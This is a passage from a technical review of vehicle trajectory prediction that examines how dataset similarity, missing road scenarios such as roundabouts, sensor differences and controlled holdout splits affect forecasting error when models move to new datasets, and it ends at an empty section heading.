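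Scenario difficulty also affects transfer error. Errors were low for transfer between German motorway datasets and markedly higher for transfer to the roundabout datasets rounD and openDD, even from other urban data, although most of the divergences between datasets were of the same order in both cases.

Another experiment in the supplement avoids this problem by comparing different training datasets on the same test data. For each test dataset, Westny and colleagues picked one training dataset by a simple rule and checked how it ranked among the 23 candidates.

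| Rule for choosing the training dataset | Mean rank | Among the best three | Error above the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest KL divergence | 3.0 | 83% | 21% |
| Closest mean speed | 6.3 | 38% | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 9.1 | 21% | 243% |
| Random choice | 11.9 | 13% | 667% |

This is better evidence than the correlation of 0.811. Difficulty cannot explain it, and the divergence clearly outperformed speed.

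Five of the 24 datasets contain only pedestrians, and 210 of the 552 pairs include at least one of them. A difference between groups can raise a correlation even if the measure is useless within each group. Suppose three pairs have divergences of 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres, and three others have divergences of 101, 102 and 103 and errors of 3.3, 3.2 and 3.1 metres. Within each group, error falls as divergence rises, but the rank correlation across all six pairs is 0.54. Westny and colleagues do not report the correlation for the 342 pairs without pedestrian datasets. The selection experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because, even if all five pedestrian datasets are among its 20 successes, the rule still found one of the best three sources for 15 of the other 19 datasets.

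The 552 pairs are also not independent, since each dataset appears in 46 of them. If Waymo is unusually hard to forecast, errors rise in all 23 pairs that test on it. The reported interval of 0.782 to 0.840 therefore looks too narrow for a sample of 24 datasets.

The researchers chose the settings for the covariance partly by how well the resulting divergences matched the transfer errors. This probably raised the correlation only a little, because the best setting for each of the four embedding sizes gave between 0.736 and 0.817. But adding more of the fixed spread reduced the median divergence from about 1.2 million to 1,380, while the correlation fell only from 0.817 to 0.811. A divergence of 358 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same encoder and settings.

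Finally, the encoder had trained on all 24 datasets, whereas an engineer would want to assess a dataset new to the encoder. Westny and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder without Waymo and two others, exiD (German motorways) and uniD (a German university campus). It placed Waymo closest to the original Argoverse and next to Lyft Level 5, another US dataset recorded from cars. In the transfer tests, only models trained on those two datasets had reasonably competitive errors on Waymo. The second encoder gave divergences of 134 and 968 between nuScenes and Waymo, depending on the direction. The asymmetry ran the same way as before, but the ratio fell from about 100 to 7. The researchers did not recompute the overall correlation with this encoder.

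### Motorways, intersections and roundabouts

Some of the 24 datasets, such as INTERACTION and Waymo, mix several functional scenarios, while others cover mainly one road type. The table shows the supplement's divergences between five of the latter, computed with the second encoder. SIND was filmed at signalised intersections in China, and openDD at German roundabouts.

| Test data | Trained on inD | Trained on SIND | Trained on rounD | Trained on openDD | Trained on highD |
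|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inD, intersections | – | 46 | 113 | 107 | 5,940 |
| SIND, intersections | 48 | – | 87 | 76 | 5,640 |
| rounD, roundabouts | 843 | 733 | – | 73 | 7,880 |
| openDD, roundabouts | 558 | 474 | 81 | – | 6,360 |
| highD, motorways | 20,900 | 16,600 | 7,200 | 8,850 | – |

The similarities between datasets match their road types well. The two intersection datasets are close to each other despite coming from different countries, and so are the two roundabout datasets. Motorway data are far from both types. Roundabout data cover intersections much better than intersection data cover roundabouts, perhaps because vehicles at a roundabout drive both nearly straight paths and long curves.

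Whether the errors follow this pattern depends on how one measures them. SCOUT's final error rose more in metres from inD to rounD (divergence 843) than from rounD to inD (divergence 113), as the divergences suggest, but it rose less in percent. Quintanar and colleagues' results fit the pattern less well. At rounD's roundabouts, their mapless network did slightly better after training on intersections than on other roundabouts, although the table implies a clear advantage for roundabout data.

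The agreement is clearer for motorways. Westny and colleagues found it noticeably harder to transfer models from city streets to motorways than in the other direction. Motorway traffic is easy to forecast for a model trained on it, so the high errors of models transferred from city streets must come mainly from unfamiliarity.

The unfamiliar element may be the speed more than the road, though. When inD is the test set, AD4CHE, a dataset of congested Chinese motorways, has a divergence of 238 as training data, compared with 5,940 for highD. By this embedding-based measure, congested motorway traffic is better training data for inD's Aachen intersections than free-flowing motorway traffic. That may be true for three-second forecasts of slow vehicles, but a traffic jam contains no examples of drivers turning across oncoming traffic.

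Similarity is also an uncertain predictor of transfer between datasets recorded with different sensors. Several drone datasets have low divergences from datasets recorded by cars, and Westny and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer between them is possible. But *HetroD* (2026), a paper on a drone dataset of mixed traffic, reports especially large losses in accuracy when a predictor trained on drone data is applied to recordings made by cars.

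A single bell curve also represents rare scenarios poorly. In a one-dimensional example, ordinary scenes have a mean of 0 and roundabouts a mean of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. With no roundabouts in the training data, the divergence of a roundabout test set is 12.5. If 2 percent of the training scenes are roundabouts, a curve with two separate peaks gives a divergence of about 3.8, but a single bell curve fitted to all the training scenes gives 8.1. This difference matters because a few relevant examples can help a great deal. In Winkelmann's experiment, 200 samples of the combined scenario removed most of the error.

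### Similarity between single sites and single scenes

A few studies have compared units smaller than whole datasets. *Lifelong Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Framework Based on Generative Replay* (2021) uses a conditional KL divergence, which compares how vehicles' future motion depends on their past motion and their neighbours. Two sites with similar vehicle positions and speeds can still differ on this measure because their drivers react differently.

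The paper's experiments include a model trained on 15 minutes of traffic on the US 101 motorway and never adjusted afterwards, and a model trained jointly on all the recordings, which can serve as the reference for familiar scenarios. The errors below are root-mean-square position errors after five seconds. The paper computes each divergence in both directions.

| Test recording | Divergences from the training recording | Trained on US 101 only | Trained on all recordings | Difference |
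|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 101, ten minutes of later traffic | 17 and 20 | 5.67 m | 5.92 m | −4% |
| I-80 motorway, US | 22 and 29 | 9.57 m | 6.80 m | +41% |
| Merge, China | 98 and 75 | 4.86 m | 4.09 m | +19% |
| highD motorway, Germany | 503 and 88 | 12.25 m | 7.01 m | +75% |

The recordings with the highest and lowest divergence also had the largest and smallest losses, but the loss was larger on I-80 than at the Chinese merge, which has a much higher divergence. Raw errors match the divergence less well, because the merge had the lowest error despite having the second-highest divergence. Four recordings are too few for a firm conclusion.

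Lin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Interactive Behavior Learning With Traffic Divergence Measurement*, applied nearly the same measure to sites from the INTERACTION dataset. They trained a mapless predictor at one site, continued its training at a second, and then retested it at the first. When the predictor trained at a US intersection and then at the Chinese merge, its ADE at the intersection was 112 percent higher than before it trained at the merge. The merge also diverged most from the intersection. Whichever other site the predictor started at, training at the merge still caused the largest rise in error.

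This experiment measures forgetting, not transfer to an unseen scenario, because the predictor had already trained at the test site. The merge was also the only Chinese site, so country and road type changed together. Results from a longer sequence of sites offer a further hint about road types. After the predictor had trained at an intersection, a roundabout and then the merge, its ADE at the intersection was 4.82 metres. Further training at a second US roundabout reduced this to 2.74 metres without new data from the intersection, so it evidently restored some of what the predictor needed there.

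Engineers already use distances between scenes to select training data. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a closed-loop driving challenge, uses them to find new scenes related to earlier failures. In a visual check of the distance, the nearest scenes had similar road layouts, curves and traffic density, and the farthest ones did not. This supports using the distance to describe how similar scenes are, but it does not show that the distance predicts error.

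Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, compared a score for individual scenes with prediction error. They represent each scene as a graph of lanes, crossings and road users, and search it for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout, approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead. They then count how many training scenes $c(s)$ contain the same combination of patterns as scene $s$, and combine the count with an estimate of complexity:

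$$\text{Competence}(s) = \frac{\min(n,\, c(s))}{n}\,\big(1 - \text{Complexity}(s)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that counts as enough. If $n$ is 2,000, a scene with 500 matches and a complexity of 0.2 scores 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

The researchers trained the AutoBot predictor on nuPlan recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. The correlation between the score and the error was −0.092 for minADE and −0.103 for the miss rate. Both correlations are negative, as expected, but the score accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in either measure. The miss rate even rose with the score when the score was low.

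Part of the reason may be that the nine patterns omit some differences between places, such as traffic driving on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. The score also multiplies familiarity by simplicity, so its correlation does not show how much familiarity alone matters. An unfamiliar scene can still be easy to predict. In one scene with a low score, AutoBot correctly predicted that a car would stay stopped behind another.

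Averaging over whole datasets helps explain the contrast with the correlation of 0.811, because it smooths out most of the variation between individual scenes. A measure can therefore rank datasets well and still be a poor predictor of performance in a single scene, such as one roundabout.

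## What tests on a different dataset show

Westny and colleagues attribute failed transfer between datasets to a combination of road layout, driving behaviour and sensing, but their similarity scores do not separate the three. Other research groups have looked more closely at a few pairs of datasets. Most of their tests use newer predictors and cover far more road than the older experiments with intersections and roundabouts, but switching datasets changes much more than the scenarios.

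### What changes along with the scenarios

Software estimates recorded tracks from camera, laser or drone data, and their quality varies. In the doctoral thesis *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, Yao (2026) estimated the noise for a vehicle 20 metres away at about 3 centimetres in Waymo, 6 in Argoverse 2 and 18 in the original Argoverse.

Even these small distances matter to a predictor that infers speed from positions. Suppose a car's last two positions, 0.1 seconds apart, are each 3 centimetres off in opposite directions. The speed calculated from them is wrong by 0.6 metres per second, which puts the forecast 2.5 metres off after 4.1 seconds. A network with several seconds of history can average out most of this error, but how much averaging it learns to do depends on the noise in its training data.

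The datasets also differ in timing and completeness. In the original Argoverse, 23 percent of tracks deviate from the nominal rate of ten positions per second, and some tracks that should last 5 seconds last up to 25. In Waymo, 19 percent of the tracks for vehicles whose motion is to be forecast have gaps where the vehicle was hidden or out of range. Argoverse 2 avoids these gaps by choosing targets that stay in view throughout.

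Argoverse 2 maps give only the two end points of a straight lane segment, while Waymo maps place points all along it. Waymo's segments also tend to be longer and more curved. A network that processes lanes as chains of points may therefore receive quite different inputs for identical streets.

The Argoverse 2 and Waymo teams searched their recordings for difficult scenes, and Waymo's team favoured road users that change speed or direction. Demmler and colleagues did not select their German and American scenes this way. Their data include country roads and motorways, with speeds up to 150 km/h, while Argoverse 2 concentrates on city centres, with speeds up to about 70 km/h.

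### UniTraj's common format

UniTraj removes the differences between datasets that are easy to eliminate in software. It centers each scene on the road user whose path is being predicted, drops the height coordinate, and keeps position, velocity and heading, from which it computes acceleration. In their main tests, Feng and colleagues used only vehicles and had every model predict the next 6 seconds from 2 seconds of history.

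The program also places map points 0.5 metres apart along straight lines between the recorded ones. This adds no detail to nuScenes, which has a point about every metre, but the missing detail hardly matters because, in a bend with a radius of 10 metres, a straight line 1 metre long is off the curve by little more than a centimetre.

The table gives MTR's Brier-FDE after this conversion, which leaves the differences in noise, cities and scene selection.

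| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Each column compares models on the same test scenes, so the difficulty of the scenes cannot explain differences within a column. On nuScenes, the model trained on Waymo had only 8 percent more error than the model trained on nuScenes. When both were tested on Waymo, the nuScenes model had 246 percent more error than the Waymo model.

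Part of that loss arises because the reference model was trained on 1.8 million Waymo trajectories, while the nuScenes model was trained on 32,000 from its own dataset. Feng and colleagues repeated the test using the smaller AutoBot predictor and 30,000 trajectories from each dataset. The loss fell from 179 to 114 percent, mostly because the Waymo model's error on its own dataset rose from 2.47 to 3.22. The nuScenes model's error on Waymo barely changed, from 6.89 to 6.88.

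Prediction error also rises when a model is tested in a new city within a single dataset, nuPlan. This comparison used 10,000 samples per city and kept the dataset's general format and collection process fixed. In Boston, AutoBot's error (Brier-FDE) was 2.2 after training there, 2.7 after training in Pittsburgh and 3.5 after training in Singapore. Over all six changes of city, error rose by 23 to 104 percent, as much as in some of the changes between datasets. The side of the road people drive on explains only part of this, since the Boston model's error rose slightly more in Pittsburgh (71 percent), where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore (62 percent), where they drive on the left.

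Sorting the nuScenes results by manoeuvre gives the clearest sign of missing scenarios. Training MTR on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone cut its error on straight driving only from 2.58 to 2.31, but cut it from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns and from 8.13 to 2.98 on right U-turns. Both versions had trained on nuScenes tracks and maps, so differences in recording cannot easily explain these gains. The extra data evidently supplied examples of manoeuvres that nuScenes lacks, though the U-turn figures must rest on few test cases because nuScenes contains few U-turns.

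### Between Argoverse 2 and German roads

Demmler and colleagues gave their dataset the same structure as Argoverse 2, with 5 seconds of history and 6 seconds to predict, so that QCNet could run on both without changes.

| Training data | German-US data (minFDE / FDE of one forecast) | Argoverse 2 (minFDE / FDE of one forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| German-US data | 0.69 / 2.39 m | 0.99 / 3.82 m |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.37 / 5.21 m | 0.60 / 2.08 m |

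On the German-US scenes, the model trained on Argoverse 2 had twice the minFDE of the model trained on the German-US dataset. In the reverse test, the German-US model's minFDE was 65 percent higher than the Argoverse 2 model's, even though the German-US dataset is much smaller.

Roundabouts are one likely reason, since they are common in the German-US data but rare in Argoverse 2. Demmler and colleagues show a roundabout scene in which the Argoverse 2 model has trouble keeping its forecasts on the road, while the other model's forecasts follow the curve. This is only one scene, and they give no average error for roundabouts.

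The asymmetry allows a rough estimate of how much unfamiliar road types reduce accuracy. The German-US model's training data includes city streets, so the 0.39 metres of accuracy it loses on Argoverse 2 probably come mostly from differences in tracking, maps, places and scene selection. If those differences have the same effect in the other direction, they account for more than half of the 0.68 metres lost there, which leaves about 0.3 metres for roundabouts, country roads and motorways. But the effect may not be equal, and at motorway speeds the same relative error covers more metres.

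To compare countries without changing the dataset, Demmler and colleagues divided their own data by city. The figures are minFDE.

| Training data | Stuttgart | Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 0.71 m | 0.58 m |
| Stuttgart | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| Sunnyvale | 1.78 m | 0.71 m |

The Stuttgart model did as well in Sunnyvale as the model trained there, but the local model is a weak reference for measuring the effect of changing country, because there is less Sunnyvale data and more of it comes from motorways. The model trained on both cities is a better reference. It had an error of 0.58 metres in Sunnyvale, and the Stuttgart model's error was 22 percent higher.

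Dataset size also affects the Sunnyvale model's very large error in Stuttgart. The model may have had too few training examples overall, or too few of country roads and roundabouts like Stuttgart's. Training on equal numbers of scenes from each city, as Feng and colleagues did with nuPlan, would rule out the first explanation.

### Matching Argoverse 2 and Waymo

Yao and colleagues and the later thesis went further in making the Argoverse 2 and Waymo datasets alike. They gave every predictor 5 seconds of history and scored 4.1 seconds of forecast, the most Waymo's 9.1-second scenes allow. They kept only lane centrelines and crosswalks from the maps, and chose one fully visible target per scene. This left about 200,000 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,000 from Waymo.

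The matching also made Waymo's scenes easier. Waymo's makers chose targets that do something difficult after the first 1.1 seconds, and with 5 seconds of history, some of those manoeuvres are over before the forecast begins. Yao measured this by dividing the distances a vehicle covers forwards and sideways by the distance it would cover at constant speed. Driving straight at a steady speed scores (1, 0). A car at 10 metres per second would travel 41 metres in 4.1 seconds, so if it brakes and covers 20.5 metres, it scores (0.5, 0). Waymo's scores lie closer to (1, 0) with the longer history than with the original one.

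#### Polynomial trajectories

Yao's own predictor, EP ("Everything Polynomial"), describes tracks, lanes and forecasts as smooth curves:

$$x(\tau) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \binom{N}{n}\,\tau^n (1-\tau)^{N-n}\, w_n, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

Here $\tau$ runs from the start of the curve to its end, and the $w_n$ are control points that pull the curve towards them. Evenly spaced control points on a line describe a car driving straight at constant speed. If the last few are closer together, the car is braking.

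For the 5-second history, $N$ is 5, so six control points (12 numbers) replace 50 positions (100 numbers). The curve cannot jitter from one moment to the next, so it smooths out much of the tracking noise. It loses little real motion, because curves of this degree fit Waymo's 5-second vehicle tracks to within about 2 centimetres on average. Lanes use $N = 3$, and a straight road is represented the same way whether the map gives it two points or twenty.

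The network estimates the car's position, velocity and acceleration 3 and 6 seconds ahead. These six values and the car's current position determine the seven control points of a curve with $N = 6$. The forecast therefore starts where the car is and stays smooth.

#### Training on the other road users

A scene has one target but often dozens of other road users, whose motion can serve as additional training examples. Yao calls this data augmentation and compares two forms. The existing predictor Forecast-MAE and the EP-F version of EP forecast one path for each of the other road users, in coordinates centred on the target. QCNet and the EP-Q version forecast six paths for every road user, including the target, in that road user's own coordinates.

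Equal treatment helped much more when models were trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo. It cut the rise in QCNet's single-forecast FDE from 1.80 to 1.07 metres, while the other form did not reduce the rise in Forecast-MAE's minADE. When models were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, equal treatment still helped EP-Q but not QCNet.

#### Errors in both directions

The table sets each transferred model's minFDE against that of the same predictor trained on the test dataset.

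| Predictor | Waymo test, trained on Waymo | Waymo test, trained on Argoverse 2 | Loss | Argoverse 2 test, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 test, trained on Waymo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 m | 1.02 m | 45% | 0.70 m | 1.21 m | 73% |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 m | 1.54 m | 85% | 0.79 m | 1.37 m | 73% |
| EP-F | 0.82 m | 1.38 m | 68% | 0.87 m | 1.33 m | 54% |
| EP-Q | 0.80 m | 1.15 m | 43% | 0.92 m | 1.20 m | 30% |

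The rankings changed between datasets. Of the four models trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q ranked last on that dataset but second to QCNet on Waymo, while Forecast-MAE fell from second to last. When each model made a single forecast, EP-Q beat QCNet on Waymo, with a final displacement error of 2.94 metres against 3.37.

EP's small size, as well as its use of polynomials, may help it generalise to a different dataset. EP has 0.3 million parameters, compared with 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE and 7.6 million for QCNet, and a smaller network has less capacity to memorise the peculiarities of one dataset. Testing a network of EP's size that takes ordinary sequences of points as input would help to separate the two explanations.

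EP-Q transferred better from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction, when measured against models trained on the test dataset. Its single-forecast ADE was 26 percent higher than theirs on Argoverse 2 after training on Waymo, and 39 percent higher on Waymo after training on Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues had expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce more transferable models and were surprised to find the opposite. Much of their surprise comes from comparing each model's error on the two datasets. By that measure, EP-Q's error fell by 2 percent from Argoverse 2 to Waymo and rose by 78 percent from Waymo to Argoverse 2, but Argoverse 2 is harder for EP-Q even after training there.

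The same holds for Forecast-MAE and EP-F. QCNet is the exception, perhaps because it ran out of memory on Waymo's detailed maps and could be trained there only with the 50 road users and 150 map elements nearest the target. Some imbalance remains for all four predictors because they kept settings tuned for Argoverse 2 and were trained to forecast 6 seconds on that dataset but 4.1 seconds on Waymo.

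Yao suggests that predictors may transfer poorly from Waymo because of its cleaner tracks, its easier matched scenes or the choice of settings, but did not test these explanations separately. Yao does not mention missing road types among them. Every predictor performed at least 30 percent worse, even though both datasets come from American cities.

### Mixed traffic in Taiwan

*HetroD* contains 17.5 hours of drone recordings from six places in Taiwan, where scooters outnumber cars and weave between them. Its tests follow the UniTraj procedure. The table shows Brier-FDE for MTR and includes a second drone dataset, SIND, which was recorded at intersections in China.

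| Training data | Tested on Waymo | Tested on SIND | Tested on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (30 percent of it) | 2.28 | 4.26 | 6.71 |
| SIND | 26.34 | 2.06 | 3.30 |
| HetroD | 26.49 | 3.71 | 0.44 |

The Waymo model's error in Taiwan was 15 times the local model's 0.44, but the local model was trained and tested on a random split of scenes from the same six places. When it was tested at places it hadn't trained on, its error was 1.17. This is the fairer comparison because the Waymo model had never seen these places either, and its error was still almost six times as high. Changing the time of day from the morning rush to late morning made practically no difference.

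The error of Wayformer, the other predictor in the study, rose from 0.75 to 1.53 at new places, and was 10.75 in Taiwan after training on Waymo. But on nuScenes, the Waymo-trained model had a lower error (2.67) than a Wayformer trained on nuScenes (2.99).

The paper attributes the gap between drone and car recordings mainly to viewpoint. MTR searches for forecasts around typical end points, which it normally takes from its training data. The gap stayed large even when it used end points from the test dataset, so mismatched end points are a less likely explanation. But the drone and car recordings also differ in traffic. SIND, like HetroD, has more pedestrians and two-wheelers than cars, which could also explain why the model trained on it did better in Taiwan than the one trained on Waymo.

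Errors by type of road user suggest that unfamiliar behaviour is one cause of the loss in accuracy. On two-wheelers, the Waymo model had an error of 8.69, compared with 1.16 for the local model. The gap was much smaller but still large for cars and other larger vehicles, with errors of 3.64 and 0.83. Scooter riding therefore cannot explain all of the loss, though drivers surrounded by scooters may also behave differently.

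### Adding new sites

The drone's viewpoint alone is not enough to ruin transfer to nuScenes, which was recorded by sensors on a car. In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) tested ScePT, a predictor that groups interacting road users, with one forecast over four seconds. After training only on drone recordings of a busy junction in Munich, its FDE for vehicles on nuScenes was 3.05 metres, compared with 3.00 metres for a model trained on nuScenes itself.

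Training on both nuScenes and the Munich data reduced the error to 1.67 metres, a 44 percent improvement. Selzer and Flohr attribute this to the dense traffic in Munich, but the 505 Munich scenes also doubled the number of training scenes. They did not test whether 505 more scenes from nuScenes would have helped as much. Adding two more German sites and one in San Francisco did not reduce the error for vehicles any further (1.73 and 1.72 metres).

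Training on more sites did not always help within the drone data either. At the San Francisco intersection, the model trained only on Munich data had an FDE of 0.80 metres for vehicles. Adding data from a car park in Sindelfingen and a suburban junction in Stuttgart raised it to 0.98, and adding San Francisco's own data lowered it to 0.60. All four sites use the same recording method, so the site's unfamiliarity must account for most of the difference between 0.98 and 0.60. It is unclear whether the four-way layout, the local drivers or just the position of the lanes made the site unfamiliar.

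### Separating scenarios from everything else

Missing scenarios probably explain a substantial part of the performance loss on the German-US data and of nuScenes models' errors on turns. They probably explain less of the loss for Argoverse 2 and Waymo, although Waymo contains about twice the proportion of turns. In Taiwan, the scenarios, places and viewpoint all changed together, and no published results show how much of the loss each caused.

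Sorting the test scenes by scenario would give a better estimate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Argoverse 2 model had an error of 1.2 metres on ordinary German streets and 2.5 metres at roundabouts, while the locally trained model had errors of 0.7 and 1.0 metres. The Argoverse 2 model's error would then be 0.5 metres larger on ordinary streets and 1.5 metres larger at roundabouts. The difference between those two gaps, 1.0 metre, would be the estimated effect of having no roundabouts in the training data.

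This estimate assumes that differences in tracking and maps increase error equally in both places. That is doubtful, because a predictor depends more on the map where the road curves. The roundabout holdout that could compare feature sets would also avoid this assumption if other scenes replaced the roundabouts in training. Any error at roundabouts beyond the full local model's would then come from the missing scenario.

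## Removing one kind of scenario from a dataset to measure the loss

Researchers can withhold one kind of scene from training and then test the predictor on it. Because all the scenes come from one dataset, the sensors, tracking software and map format stay the same. Navarro and colleagues turned this into a general method in *ControlledShifts*, which also supplied the crowded Waymo scenes on which mean minFDE rose by 21.1 percent. They also withheld scenes with a high safety score and scenes with unusual roads.

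### Two functions that define a split

A characterisation function $c$ maps each scene $s$ to a number or a list of numbers, $c(s)$. A splitting function $f$ then compares these values across scenes and marks each scene as seen or unseen. For example, $c$ might count parked cars and $f$ might withhold the 15 percent of scenes with the most. Researchers test another kind of novelty by replacing only $c$.

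Every split divides the same roughly 45,000 Waymo scenes into 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing. The validation scenes are the same kind as the training scenes, while the test scenes are the kind withheld from training. The measured loss is the difference in error between the validation and test scenes.

For the crowded split, $c$ is the number of road users that Roelofs and colleagues' labellers had judged irrelevant. The researchers delete these road users from the test scenes only.

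For the safety split, $c$ is a score of how close a scene comes to an accident. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan et al., 2026) describes a toolkit that computes such scores from each road user's own motion and from possible conflicts between pairs. Suppose a car at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind a car at 10 metres per second. It closes the gap at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds, and it would have to brake at 5² / (2 × 20), or about 0.6 metres per second squared, to avoid a crash. A shorter time to collision or harder required braking raises the score. The toolkit caps each measure, adds the measures up with weights, counts road users near the ego vehicle more heavily and divides the total by the number of road users.

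That division may explain why the crowded and safety test sets barely overlap. In a scene with hundreds of bystanders, one dangerous encounter has little effect on the average. Shared scenes make up 1 percent of the two sets combined, compared with about 8 percent for two random selections of 15 percent.

For the road split, $c$ turns the lane map into a graph, a network of points and links, and describes how heat would spread through it. If one unit of heat is placed on a point and flows along the links, the amount left there depends on the nearest links after a short time and on the layout of the whole graph after a long time. The descriptor, NetLSD, adds up the heat left at all starting points for a range of times. Navarro and colleagues grouped the descriptions into ten clusters and withheld the clusters most clearly separated from the rest. These contain mainly long, parallel, nearly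 straight roads with few crossings, while the complicated intersections stayed in the training data.

None of the three splits withholds a functional scenario, since roundabouts or U-turns can occur in both the training and the test scenes. Other researchers have withheld single manoeuvres from Argoverse, but they did so to test methods for detecting unfamiliar scenes.

### Errors on the withheld scenes

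Navarro and colleagues trained four transformer-based predictors: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and a version of MTR reduced to 27.2 million. A fifth, much smaller network receives only the ego vehicle's past track, without a map or neighbours. The table shows how much minFDE changed from the validation scenes to the test scenes.

| Split | Track-only model | AutoBot | SceneTransformer | Wayformer | MTR | Mean of all five |
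|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +1.2% | −0.7% | +1.3% | +0.9% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| Crowded | +12.3% | +27.4% | +23.2% | +21.3% | +21.3% | +21.1% |
| Safety | +3.0% | +21.2% | +8.1% | +11.5% | +10.6% | +10.9% |
| Roads | −4.6% | +36.6% | +17.5% | +8.0% | +7.6% | +13.0% |

The track-only model lowers the mean loss for all three special splits. Without it, the means are 23.3 percent for crowded scenes, 12.9 percent for the safety split and 17.4 percent for unusual roads. AutoBot raises the means because it has the largest loss on each split. Its results are also peculiar, since its minADE (2.91 metres) is larger than its minFDE (2.76 metres) on the familiar scenes of the safety split. For the other models, minADE is between a third and two-fifths of minFDE, as expected when errors grow with time.

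The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted trajectory comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path. It rose by an average of 25.6 percent on the safety split, even though this split had the smallest rise in minFDE. It fell by 21.9 percent on the crowded split, but most of the other road users were no longer present, so fewer collisions were possible.

### Quality and stability scores

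To compare predictors across the splits, Navarro and colleagues define two scores, both based on the ratio of a reference error to the predictor's error:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{reference error}}{\text{predictor's error}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the predictor did better than the reference. For quality, the reference is the track-only model on the same split. For stability, it is the predictor's own result under the random split. In both cases the researchers compute one ratio for the seen scenes and one for the unseen scenes, take their geometric mean, and average over the set $\mathcal{M}$ of five error measures (minADE, minFDE, Brier-FDE, miss rate and collision rate):

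$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sqrt{\rho_{m,\text{seen}}\;\rho_{m,\text{unseen}}}$$

Under the random split, Wayformer had a minFDE of 2.306 metres on validation scenes and 2.327 metres on test scenes. On the road split, these errors were 2.717 and 2.934 metres. The minFDE term of its stability score is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.306}{2.717}\times\frac{2.327}{2.934}} = \sqrt{0.849 \times 0.793} \approx 0.82$$

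The terms for minADE, Brier-FDE and miss rate range from 0.81 to 0.84, but the collision term is 1.14, which raises Wayformer's stability on this split to 0.89. Averaging each score over the three special splits gives the following ranking.

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
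| Track-only model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, largely because stability is measured relative to a predictor's own error. On the crowded split, the track-only model's minFDE rose by 1.39 metres, the most of any model, but that was only 12.3 percent of its starting error of 11.36 metres. Wayformer's rose by 0.52 metres, the least of any model, but that was 21.3 percent of its starting 2.43 metres. A model without a map makes large errors everywhere and has less accuracy to lose. Navarro and colleagues note that the formula does not make this reversal inevitable, and that a predictor could lead on both scores.

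The stability scores also reflect effects that have little to do with robustness. On the crowded split, MTR's collision term is 1.23 because the researchers had deleted most of the cars from the test scenes. That term raises MTR's score to 0.99, which suggests almost no loss, while the other four terms average 0.93. The track-only model ranks first only because it scores 1.19 on the road split. It scores 0.95 on the other two splits, which would put it fourth if only those counted.

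The researchers trained each model only once per split, so chance differences between training runs are another problem. When SceneTransformer trained without the safety-relevant scenes, its minFDE was 3.83 metres on familiar scenes and 4.14 metres on the withheld ones. When it trained on a random mixture of both kinds, its error on such a mixture was 4.33 metres. A model trained on both kinds should not do worse on the mixture than a model trained on only one kind does on either part. Chance is the most likely explanation, and it can evidently change errors by as much as the safety split does. It affects the gaps between seen and unseen scenes less than the stability scores, because both errors in a gap come from the same trained model.

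### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

The gap between seen and unseen scenes mixes difficulty with unfamiliarity. Let model $A$ train without the withheld kind and model $B$ with it, and let $E$ be the error. The gap is then the sum of two parts:

$$E_A(\text{unseen}) - E_A(\text{seen}) = \underbrace{E_B(\text{unseen}) - E_A(\text{seen})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{E_A(\text{unseen}) - E_B(\text{unseen})}_{\text{unfamiliarity}}$$

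*ControlledShifts* reports only $A$'s errors for each kind of scene. On the crowded split, Wayformer's minFDE was 2.43 metres on seen scenes and 2.94 on unseen ones, a gap of 0.51 metres. If a Wayformer trained on crowded scenes reached 2.80 metres on the same test, 0.37 metres of that gap would be due to difficulty and 0.14 to unfamiliarity.

The track-only model gives a rough indication of difficulty. Deleting bystanders cannot affect it, and an odd road layout cannot affect it directly because it has no map. Its minFDE fell by 4.6 percent on the withheld roads, which suggests that traffic on these mostly straight roads is slightly easier to forecast. The four full predictors still did worse there, so unfamiliarity probably caused their losses, and the measured gaps may understate its effect. On the crowded split, the track-only model's error rose by 12.3 percent, about half the average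 rise for the full predictors, so difficulty may account for a good part of their loss.

This indication is imperfect because motion can be unfamiliar too. If the withheld scenes contain unusual speeds, the track-only model may do badly because it had too little training on them. Its result on the withheld roads also depends on the error measure, since its miss rate there rose by 6.7 percent while its minFDE fell.

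Another partial remedy is to compare test sets of similar difficulty, as Stoler and colleagues did in *LongComp*. Navarro and colleagues' toolkit can compute Feng and colleagues' Kalman difficulty, but *ControlledShifts* does not break down its errors by that measure.

### What a model trained on the withheld scenes would add

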